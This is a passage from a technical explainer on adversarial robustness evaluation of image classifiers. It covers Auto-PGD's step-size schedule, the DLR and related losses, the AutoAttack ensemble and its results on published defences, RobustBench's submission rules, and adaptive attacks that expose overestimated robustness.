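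More iterations do not help a run that alternates like this. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step was extremely small, and such small steps did not improve the final results. The number of iterations in a PGD evaluation is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Each iteration of APGD takes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

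u_(k+1) = P(x_k + η·s_k)

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + 0.75·(u_(k+1) − x_k) + 0.25·(x_k − x_(k−1)))

Here P is the projection onto the allowed set, η is the current step size, and s_k is the sign of the gradient for L_∞ attacks or the gradient divided by its length for L_2 attacks. The last term of the second line is momentum. Early steps are very large, so the gradient can change completely from one point to the next, and keeping a quarter of the previous move makes the path steadier. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

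The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the L_∞ ball, so one step can move a pixel from one side of the ball to the other. The early iterations explore the ball, and later iterations use smaller steps to climb from the best point found so far. APGD decides when to reduce the step at fixed checkpoints. With N iterations in total, checkpoint j comes at iteration p_j·N, rounded up, where

p_0 = 0, p_1 = 0.22, p_(j+1) = p_j + max(p_j − p_(j−1) − 0.03, 0.06)

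For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first period is long to leave time for exploration, and the periods then shrink to six iterations. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

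The 75% rule detects steps that are too long. In the example above, at most half of the moves between 0.04 and 0.06 can increase the loss, so APGD would halve the step to 0.01, which is short enough to reach 0.05. The rule about the highest loss catches cycles that the 75% rule misses. For example, a run could keep repeating four small increases and one large drop, so that 80% of its steps increase the loss. The highest-loss rule does not apply right after a reduction, so a new step size gets at least one full period before a lack of new maxima can trigger another reduction.

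After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss found so far. Short steps search only a small neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start them from the best known point.

If APGD halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, it falls to 1/256 of its initial value. At ε = 8/255, the step shrinks from 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of a level. The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so the initial step size lasts for 220 iterations in a run of 1,000 but only six in a run of 25. Researchers still use the original settings. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes APGD with the same initial step size and 75% threshold.

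Croce and Hein tested the schedule on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group and from TRADES. They ran PGD with the same momentum as APGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, and ran APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy than PGD at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

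Adapting the step size cannot fix every failure. On the toy classifier with ε = 0.07, APGD on the cross-entropy moves from the clean input straight to the corner (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), where ordinary PGD also got stuck. At the first checkpoint, only one of the 22 steps has increased the loss, so APGD halves the step size, but this doesn't help.

### A loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits

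Replacing every logit z_i with c·z_i + b, where c is positive, never changes the predicted class. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that this replacement would not change either. Cross-entropy depends on c but not on b, which is why its gradient can vanish when the logits are large. The margin loss does not depend on b either, but it is multiplied by c, so an extreme c could in principle cause numerical trouble.

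Dividing the margin by another difference of logits removes c as well, because c multiplies both differences. Write π1, π2, π3 and so on for the classes in order of their logits, highest first. The DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

The denominator needs a third logit, so the loss requires a classifier with at least three classes. If the denominator were the gap between the two highest logits, it would equal z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i for every correctly classified input. The loss would then be −1 for all such inputs, and its gradient would be zero.

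On correctly classified inputs, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second and third largest logits are equal, and approaches 0 as the second largest logit approaches that of the correct class. It is positive only if the input is misclassified.

Differentiating the ratio shows which way the loss pushes. For a correctly classified input, let m = −DLR. Then

∇DLR = [∇z_π2 − m·∇z_π3 − (1 − m)·∇z_y] / (z_y − z_π3)

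A step along this gradient tends to raise the logit of the second class and lower the logits of the third class and the correct one. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour points where the second class is close to the correct class and clearly ahead of the third. But when m is close to 1, the gradient puts much more weight on lowering the third class than on lowering the correct one, and lowering the third class does not by itself move the image closer to misclassification. Near the decision boundary, m is close to 0 and the gradient points in almost the same direction as the gradient of the margin.

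On the toy classifier the third class is the one the attack needs. At the clean input the loss is −0.6/1 = −0.6, and the correct class's logit is constant, so the gradient is

(3, 1, 4) − 0.6·(5, 5, −5) = (0, −2, 7)

APGD's first step goes to (0, −0.07, 0.07), which lowers the class 3 logit from 1 to 0.3. The run then passes through (0.0525, −0.07, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.035, 0.07) and ends at (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), the same correctly classified corner as before, with a loss of −0.06. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes neither the loss nor its gradient, so the run follows the same path. The DLR loss prevents the zero gradient that stopped PGD in this case, but not the choice of the wrong class.

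### The targeted version

A targeted run can avoid that choice. For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-highest class. For a correctly classified input, z_π1 − z_π3 would then equal z_y − z_t, and the loss would again be −1 everywhere. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this but requires at least four classes.

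With class 3 as the target, the loss at the clean toy input is −1/1.5 = −0.67 and its gradient is (2.2, 2.2, −2.2). APGD's first step reaches the misclassified corner (0.07, 0.07, −0.07). Multiplying the logits by 1,000 makes no difference here either.

A run that targets class 2 cannot give that class the highest score at this radius, so a tester has to try several targets. Croce and Hein do one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at the clean input. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class.

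### Optimisers and losses on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared the optimisers and the untargeted losses on 43 published networks trained to resist L_∞ attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows the number of networks on which APGD beat the best of the six versions, then the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the best single PGD setting. For all three losses, that setting was momentum with a step size of ε/4.

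| Loss | Networks where APGD beat all six | Average under APGD | Average under best PGD setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

Changing the loss mattered more than changing the optimiser. Switching from PGD to APGD lowered average robust accuracy by one or two points, while switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5. About half of that second drop comes from two networks on which cross-entropy fails badly. On a CIFAR-10 network from Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy under APGD was 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. On Atzmon's network, where PGD had failed until Croce and Hein rescaled the logits, the figures were 78.94% and 44.50%.

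On many ordinary adversarially trained networks, untargeted DLR is slightly weaker than cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group kept 44.56% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR. DLR's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. Across all the optimisers, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. On networks trained for L_2 robustness, the three losses gave almost the same results.

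On most of the networks where PGD beat APGD, PGD worked best with a fixed step of 2ε. One was a CIFAR-10 network trained by adversarial interpolation, which perturbs both the training images and their labels. With cross-entropy, PGD at this step size reduced the network's accuracy to 62.52%, while APGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so much that PGD with huge steps, which resembles a random search guided by gradients, works better than careful gradient ascent. On most other networks, 2ε was clearly worse than the smaller steps.

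Cross-entropy remains useful against randomised defences. It keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the predicted label has changed, so the adversarial example is more likely to stay misclassified despite the noise. In Croce and Hein's nine tests of randomised defences, APGD always did better with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR. Neither loss works well when the classifier's output jumps as the input changes, because the gradient then gives little information about the nearest wrong label.

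*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) gives a recent example of cross-entropy failing. The researchers tested APGD at an L_∞ radius of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. An attack should always succeed at that radius unless the classifier gives every image the same label. But even after extensive tuning, APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce the accuracy of one of their networks to zero. They switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, although their formula has no denominator and is therefore the margin loss.

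### What the targeted runs add

The targeted loss improves APGD much more than the better step sizes do. The table compares APGD run with five restarts on each untargeted loss and APGD run with nine targets on the targeted DLR loss. MMA training and sensible adversarial training both adjust the strength of the attack for each training image.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
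| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 49.36% | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| CIFAR-10, sensible adversarial training | 54.80% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 69.36% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 30.9% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Mądry's group | 89.40% | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Targeted DLR beat untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including the L_2 tests. The gain was usually between 1 and 4 points, but reached 12 on some defences. On ImageNet, targeting only nine of the 999 wrong classes gained 4.3 points. On MNIST, the targeted version was worse on six of the nine networks.

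The comparison is not quite equal, since nine targets take 900 iterations per image and five restarts take 500. But when Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, raised the number of APGD runs on the margin loss from one to five, the attack success rate rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on 41 of 42 CIFAR-10 networks, so most of the gain must come from trying different classes.

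### When the two halves of the margin disagree

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, give another reason why untargeted attacks fail. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If these parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

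Their illustration has one input, which starts at 0 and may change by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly and the wrong logit slowly. An attack that follows the margin's gradient therefore moves right, but the correct class still has the higher logit at +2. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong logit would move left to −2, where the predicted label changes.

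On four CIFAR-10 defences, 20 steps of PGD found more adversarial examples when the loss was only the highest wrong logit than when it was the full margin. But on a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin worked better.

Ma and his colleagues suspected that label smoothing was a major cause. This training method gives every class some probability in the label instead of giving one class 100%, which tends to make the logits of the wrong classes equal and shrink their gradients. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their own attack, which they built to deal with the imbalance, accuracy fell slightly from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain in robustness was not real.

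Their Margin Decomposition attack uses only one of the margin's two parts for its first 20 steps, switching parts at each restart. It then uses the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. On all 17 defences they tested, it beat the best of four earlier untargeted attacks, including APGD with DLR, by 0.5 to 6.4 points.

Much of that lead disappears when both attacks are targeted. On 13 of the 17 defences, the targeted version of Margin Decomposition and targeted DLR were within 0.06 points of each other. On the other four, Margin Decomposition was ahead by 0.27 to 1.52 points. Ma and colleagues concede that trying several targets partly solves the problem. Judging by their results, this solves nearly all of the problem on most defences, though some imbalance remains on networks trained with unusual labels or losses.

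### Rescaled cross-entropy

The margin and DLR losses use only two or three logits. Another way to remove the dependence on scale is to keep cross-entropy, which uses all of them, and rescale the logits at every step. Yu and Xu did this in 2023 with a loss called MIFPE:

MIFPE = CE(t·z / (z_π1 − z_π2), y), with t = 1

The attack treats the gap in the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies the gap by 1,000, so the rescaled logits stay the same.

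The value t = 1 was a choice without a theory behind it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the t that makes rounding errors smallest relative to the gradient. For a correctly classified input, the size of the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

c·(1 − p_y), where c = t / (z_π1 − z_π2)

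and p_y is the correct class's probability after rescaling. If c is small, the product is small too. If c is large, p_y approaches 1 so quickly that the product shrinks again. The improved loss, T-MIFPE, uses the t at the peak between these extremes and recomputes it at every step. Yu and colleagues give a closed formula for the peak, but its terms also depend on t, so it is really an equation to solve. With only two classes the solution is t = 1.28, and at the clean toy input it is about 1.13. Both are close to 1, which helps explain why T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on the CIFAR-10 networks in L_∞.

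With a single run of 100 steps, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 iterations, on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks in L_∞. The exception was the network with MMA training, which had a robust accuracy of 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack. T-MIFPE also beat untargeted DLR on all 15 networks, by 0.5 to 5 points. These tests used PGD with momentum and a step size that shrank on a fixed schedule, not APGD.

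Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point errors. This is clearly right for Atzmon's network, where accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.12% under T-MIFPE. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary robust networks. The margin loss has no exponentials that could round to zero, yet accuracy on TRADES was 53.94% under the margin loss, compared with 53.27% under T-MIFPE. Yu and colleagues say this is because the margin loss discards most of the logits. Rescaling also affects which wrong class the attack moves towards, even without rounding. On the toy classifier, both rescaled losses still favour class 2, and the attack ends at the usual corner, where it fails.

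*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) makes a similar claim for another new loss, reporting that its GAMA-PGD attack is significantly stronger than APGD with either cross-entropy or DLR. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, GAMA-PGD did slightly better than T-MIFPE on four of the five CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. But it left Atzmon's network at 79.69%, and in L_2 it did worse than plain cross-entropy on every network.

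*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that an attack using a margin between probabilities, instead of logits, as its loss outperforms all other individual attacks. A similar loss performed poorly in Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm search, where the size of the gradient mattered. But L_∞ attacks that use only the sign of the gradient for each step are unaffected by its size unless it rounds to zero.

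### Conjugate directions

Yamamura and colleagues kept APGD's checkpoints and its rules for halving the step but changed the direction in which it moves. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) drops the momentum term and instead adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient:

s_k = ∇L(x_k) + β_k·s_(k−1)

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η·sign(s_k))

The factor β_k depends on how much the gradient has just changed. With d_k = ∇L(x_(k−1)) − ∇L(x_k), it is

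β_k = −(∇L(x_k)·d_k) / (s_(k−1)·d_k)

The formula comes from the conjugate gradient method, first developed for solving systems of linear equations. The method finds the exact optimum of a strictly convex quadratic function in a limited number of steps. It has no such guarantee on neural networks, but its directions vary more than those of the plain gradient.

With the margin loss and five restarts, ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of 64 robust networks in L_∞. Most gains were below one percentage point, but on the network trained with MMA the success rate rose from 49.67% to 55.77%. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the networks, and the two attacks took nearly the same time per iteration.

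Yamamura and his colleagues also recorded the highest-scoring wrong class at every step on CIFAR-10. It changed at least once on 42.47% of inputs under ACG and on 1.36% under APGD. On 96.14% of the images where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two attacks ended with different highest-scoring wrong classes. This matches the toy example, where an untargeted run stays with class 2 and never switches to class 3.

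Attacks with explicit targets reach other classes more reliably. Seven CIFAR-10 networks appear both in this study and in Croce and Hein's evaluation at ε = 8/255. On all seven, targeted APGD left robust accuracy 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than ACG did, although it used 900 iterations per image and ACG used 500. For the MMA network, robust accuracy was 41.74% under targeted APGD and 44.23% under ACG.

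ACG's wider search may be more useful when there are too many classes to target each one. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) modified ACG to put more distance between consecutive points. Their version, ReACG, showed the largest improvement over ACG on ImageNet models.

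## AutoAttack, the four attacks run together

A tester rarely knows in advance which attack will fail on a new defence, so it is safest to run several and count an image as broken if any succeeds. Croce and Hein turned this into a standard procedure, AutoAttack, which combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square Attack. It uses the same settings for every classifier, so the tester only needs to supply the classifier, the norm and ε.

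### The four attacks and their order

The standard version makes up to 20 runs on each image.

| Attack | Runs | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at the clean image. Croce and Hein left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because most researchers use it that way and because it works best against randomised classifiers. Square Attack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image. It shrinks them on a schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so on CIFAR-10 the side of the square goes from about 29 pixels to about 4.

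Croce and Hein chose attacks that work in different ways, so when one fails completely on a network, another usually works. Attacks that leave similar robust accuracy can also break different images, so running them together lowers robust accuracy further than running any one alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeted APGD left 33.61% and FAB left 31.19%, but all four attacks together left 29.35%.

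To compare the attacks, Croce and Hein ran each one on the whole test set in their study. In ordinary use, the attacks run in the order listed in the table, and each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time without changing how AutoAttack counts an image.

On the toy classifier with ε = 0.07, APGD on the cross-entropy starts from the clean input and ends at the corner (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), which is still classified correctly. Targeted APGD first tries class 2, which no perturbation of this size can reach. It then tries class 3 and succeeds in one step. AutoAttack now counts the input as broken, so it does not run FAB or Square Attack on it.

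How much time the order saves depends on the network. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group labels 8,714 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly. Running all four attacks on each of these would take 16.6 million gradients and up to 43.6 million queries. But the first attack leaves only 4,475 images unbroken and the second at most 4,428, which reduces the total to about 8.9 million gradients and 22 million queries. On a network with no real robustness, the first two attacks may break every image, so the other two don't need to run.

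An image that withstands all four attacks requires 1,900 gradients and 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein estimate that this is about the average computation that the papers they tested had used in their own evaluations. FAB and Square Attack account for most of it, but they add very little to APGD's results on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the network from Mądry's group, they found adversarial examples for at most 24 of the images that APGD had missed. On six networks trained for L_2 robustness, targeted APGD alone gave the same robust accuracy as the full ensemble. FAB and Square Attack are included mainly for the unusual networks on which APGD fails.

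The released code runs the standard version by default, but testers can also select individual attacks. The documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small example with 50 images and only two APGD attacks. The classifier labelled 46 of the clean images correctly. APGD on the cross-entropy broke 19 of them and APGD on the DLR loss broke one more, which reduced accuracy to 52% after 17 seconds. An ordinary PGD attack had left it at 58%. On the full test set, the same network keeps 59.53% accuracy under the standard version. The sampling error with 50 images is about seven percentage points, so a test of this size can show that an attack works but cannot be used to rank networks. Croce and Hein also mention AutoAttack+, a version that takes slightly more computation, and they changed the ensemble for randomised classifiers.

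### Results on 49 published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences, 43 trained for L_∞ robustness and six for L_2. They got most of the networks from public releases or from the researchers who had built them, and retrained the rest with the original code. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a network.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack left 52.84% and the original paper had reported 52.81%, but that paper had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradients per image. (The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions two exceptions and five restarts for each white-box attack, which does not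 match the paper's own tables and description of the method.)

Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or less may mean little. The large differences changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation training had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, which would have made it the best of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 36.45%, and it ranked 17th, well below the network that Mądry's group had published two years earlier.

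Three CIFAR-10 networks show how the attacks in the ensemble complement one another. The second network uses ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255. All figures are robust accuracies.

| Network | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
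| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

On the network from Pang and colleagues, APGD on the cross-entropy breaks hardly any images, while targeted APGD and FAB, which do not depend on the scale of the logits, each break every image. The row also shows why AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of averaging over attacks. The four accuracies average 31.3%, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the network has no robustness. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting averages of this kind.

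Pang and colleagues also trained a second network that combined their loss with adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.48%, compared with the 55% they had reported. APGD on the cross-entropy only lowered accuracy to 57.07%, so someone who ran just that attack would have thought the published figure was correct.

Xiao and colleagues used an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest and make the scores jump, and the gradient contains no information about these jumps. FAB relies entirely on a linear estimate of the boundary and broke no images, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack, which compares scores at separate points, was the strongest of the four, but the gradient-based attacks broke another 2% of images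 that it missed.

AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% correctly showed that the defence was far weaker than its paper claimed, but it was still more than 11 points too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts on a sample of 500 images, accuracy fell to 8%. With 30 restarts, Croce and colleagues later lowered accuracy on the full test set to 7.40%.

The network from Mądry's group is typical of ordinary adversarial training. The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other, Square Attack is much weaker, and the ensemble improves on the best single attack by only 0.24 points.

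The four attacks differed greatly in how badly they could fail across the 49 networks. The last column gives the largest gap between each attack and the best single attack on the same network.

| Attack | Networks with lower accuracy than reported | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89.5 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | 11.9 points |
| FAB | 39 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 88.5 points |

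Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack. This figure excludes an ensemble of networks by Pang and colleagues, listed in the appendix to their paper, on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted APGD left 0.01%. Square Attack was still the strongest single attack on almost all of the nine MNIST networks, and on all nine it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported.

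Targeted APGD is therefore the best choice for a tester who can run only one attack. Its worst failure was on a network with jumps in its scores, but no other attack in AutoAttack was nearly as reliable.

Croce and Hein point out that some of the original evaluations overestimated robustness even though the researchers had tried to follow the published guidelines for testing defences. They blame the lack of a procedure that works without being adjusted for each new defence.

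### Classifiers with random outputs

For classifiers that add noise to their input or weights, Croce and Hein changed the ensemble so that APGD follows the average of 20 gradients at every step. This averaging technique comes from Athalye and colleagues, who call it expectation over transformation.

The averaging matters because an L_∞ step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the noise in an entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice the entry's true size, a single gradient has the right sign 69% of the time, while the average of 20 has it 99% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients per iteration means that a run of 100 iterations takes 2,000 gradients.

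To save computation, Croce and Hein ran APGD once on each untargeted loss instead of trying nine targets. Square Attack kept a new square only if it improved the average loss over 20 passes through the network, and it stopped after 1,000 iterations. They left FAB out of the ensemble because noise easily undoes its adversarial examples. They then classified each attacked image five times and averaged the results. If several attacks produced adversarial examples for an image, they used the one that fooled the classifier most often.

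Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six networks, testing three of the networks at two radii. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven and more than 25 in three. The smallest drop was from 51.48% to 45.56%, on an ensemble of noisy networks. The largest was from 47.6% to 9.92%, on an energy-based classifier called JEM. The differences for JEM are approximate because they had to estimate its reported figures from results at other radii.

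JEM's noise had so little effect that Croce and Hein attacked a version of the classifier without averaging and then tested the resulting images on the noisier versions. They also ran FAB, which left accuracy at 63.07%, compared with 11.69% for APGD on the cross-entropy. This confirmed that FAB does not suit randomized classifiers.

### RobustBench and its rules

The AutoAttack results became the starting point for RobustBench, the public leaderboard mentioned in the first section. An earlier site, RobustML, had collected claims about defences and relied on other researchers to test them, but few did. Croce and colleagues instead run AutoAttack on every submitted network themselves and publish the result. They accept a network only if it meets three conditions:

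- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation loop to classify an image.

These conditions exclude defences for which no standard attack works reliably. A network that rounds its input to a few levels has zero gradients almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a smooth replacement for the rounding step, and the best replacement differs from one defence to another. A randomised network may change its answer between queries, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently. If the classifier solves an optimisation problem for each image, computing gradients through all the steps is difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation.

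Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard attacks become available. They consider trustworthy published figures more important than including every defence. They also argue that the excluded kinds of defence often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for randomised methods with a mathematical guarantee.

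Each submission needs a public paper and the trained network, although the network can stay private. Croce and colleagues may temporarily list results they cannot check and mark them as unverified. The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if somebody has found a stronger attack.

After the experience with k-winners-take-all, they also added a warning to the code that appears when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. In that case the gradients may be misleading, and the tester needs to try other attacks before trusting the result.

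### The leading networks in 2026

The leader for CIFAR-10 in L_∞ is a wide convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images, the same network whose attacked images were discussed in the first section. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71% in April 2026. The table adds the leaders in the other main categories. The L_2 and ImageNet rows come from the May 2026 list of downloadable networks, which leaves out some leaderboard entries.

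| Dataset and norm | ε | Type of network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (convolutional) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 | 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (convolutional) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞ | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (convolutional) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L_∞ | 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

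The list has no L_2 category for ImageNet. The only L_2 ImageNet network in the 2020 study had a robust accuracy of 28.3% at ε = 3.

The best CIFAR-10 network in that study had 59.53% robust accuracy in L_∞, so the record has risen by about 14 points since then. Most of the top entries still use some form of adversarial training, now with larger networks and millions of training images from generative models.

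The leaderboard may already be out of date, since its most recent CIFAR-10 entries in L_∞ are from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies under AutoAttack of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 in L_∞ and 86.06% in L_2, both higher than the listed records. They trained a vision transformer for 10,000 passes over a mixture of real and synthetic images.

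The researchers made these measurements themselves, and the network is not in either RobustBench list. The result is still plausible, because the training method is standard and has no component that would obviously obstruct gradients. The researchers did use strong label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues suspect weakens untargeted attacks, but in a test with a smaller transformer it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 70.52% to 70.98%.

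### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. A researcher who designs an adaptive attack for one defence can use knowledge that is not built into a fixed procedure. For example, the researcher may know that one step of the classifier has a useless gradient and replace it.

Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, developers can also overfit a defence to it, even if they don't intend to cheat. They can run it after every change and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will make the network more robust, but others may only obstruct the four attacks.

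RobustBench's list of 99 CIFAR-10 networks in L_∞ gives some idea of how often AutoAttack overestimates robustness. For 83 of them, no known attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. For another 11, other attacks lowered it by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five fell by 0.37 to 11.1 points, with the largest drop for k-winners-take-all. These results are somewhat reassuring for ordinary adversarial training, but nobody may have tried to design an attack for many of the 83.

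The larger differences mostly concern defences that add a component to an already robust network. The table compares robust accuracy with and without that component. The CIFAR-100 row comes from the corresponding RobustBench list.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
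| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack but left the network slightly less robust than before under the adapted attack. Without the adapted attacks, MeanSparse would rank first on both lists.

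MeanSparse, a defence published in 2024, removes small variations of a network's internal features around their average. The output of this step is constant within that range, so its gradient there is zero. The adapted attack is APGD with a smooth approximation of the step for computing the gradient, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used against earlier defences. RobustBench's warning did not flag the problem on CIFAR-10. The warning appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks, so it does not appear when Square Attack misses the same images.

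Stable Neural ODE, from 2021, replaces part of the network with a differential equation that the classifier solves for each image. The successful attack avoided this part by running APGD on the original network and testing the resulting images on the defended one. Croce and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transfer well between robust networks, so this transfer test is an easy check for any defence built on an existing model.

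The differential equation is one defence that does extra computation at test time. Others change the image or the network's weights before they classify, often by solving an optimisation problem. An attacker who ignores this computation gets gradients for a different function from the one that assigns the label, and an attacker who includes it may get inaccurate gradients. Croce and several other researchers warned in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of such defences. RobustBench's third rule excludes defences with an optimisation loop, but a developer who tests one privately with AutoAttack can still get a misleadingly high result.

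Like weak standard attacks, adaptive attacks are unreliable tests of robustness if their designers stop too early. Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and others of recent defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many of these defences still failed against new adaptive attacks. The study also showed that averaging gradients is not always enough against randomised defences.

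Adaptive attacks can also have faulty code, as *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes. Others need to check the code for each new attack, whereas many laboratories have already used AutoAttack on many networks.

Croce and colleagues regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. AutoAttack can provide a uniform comparison of a hundred networks, provided they meet the three conditions, whereas adaptive attacks take too much expert time and usually differ between researchers. The results for MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE suggest that when a defence has an unusual component, a gain of one to five points under AutoAttack alone is too little evidence of an improvement.

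### Whether the perturbations are too easy to detect

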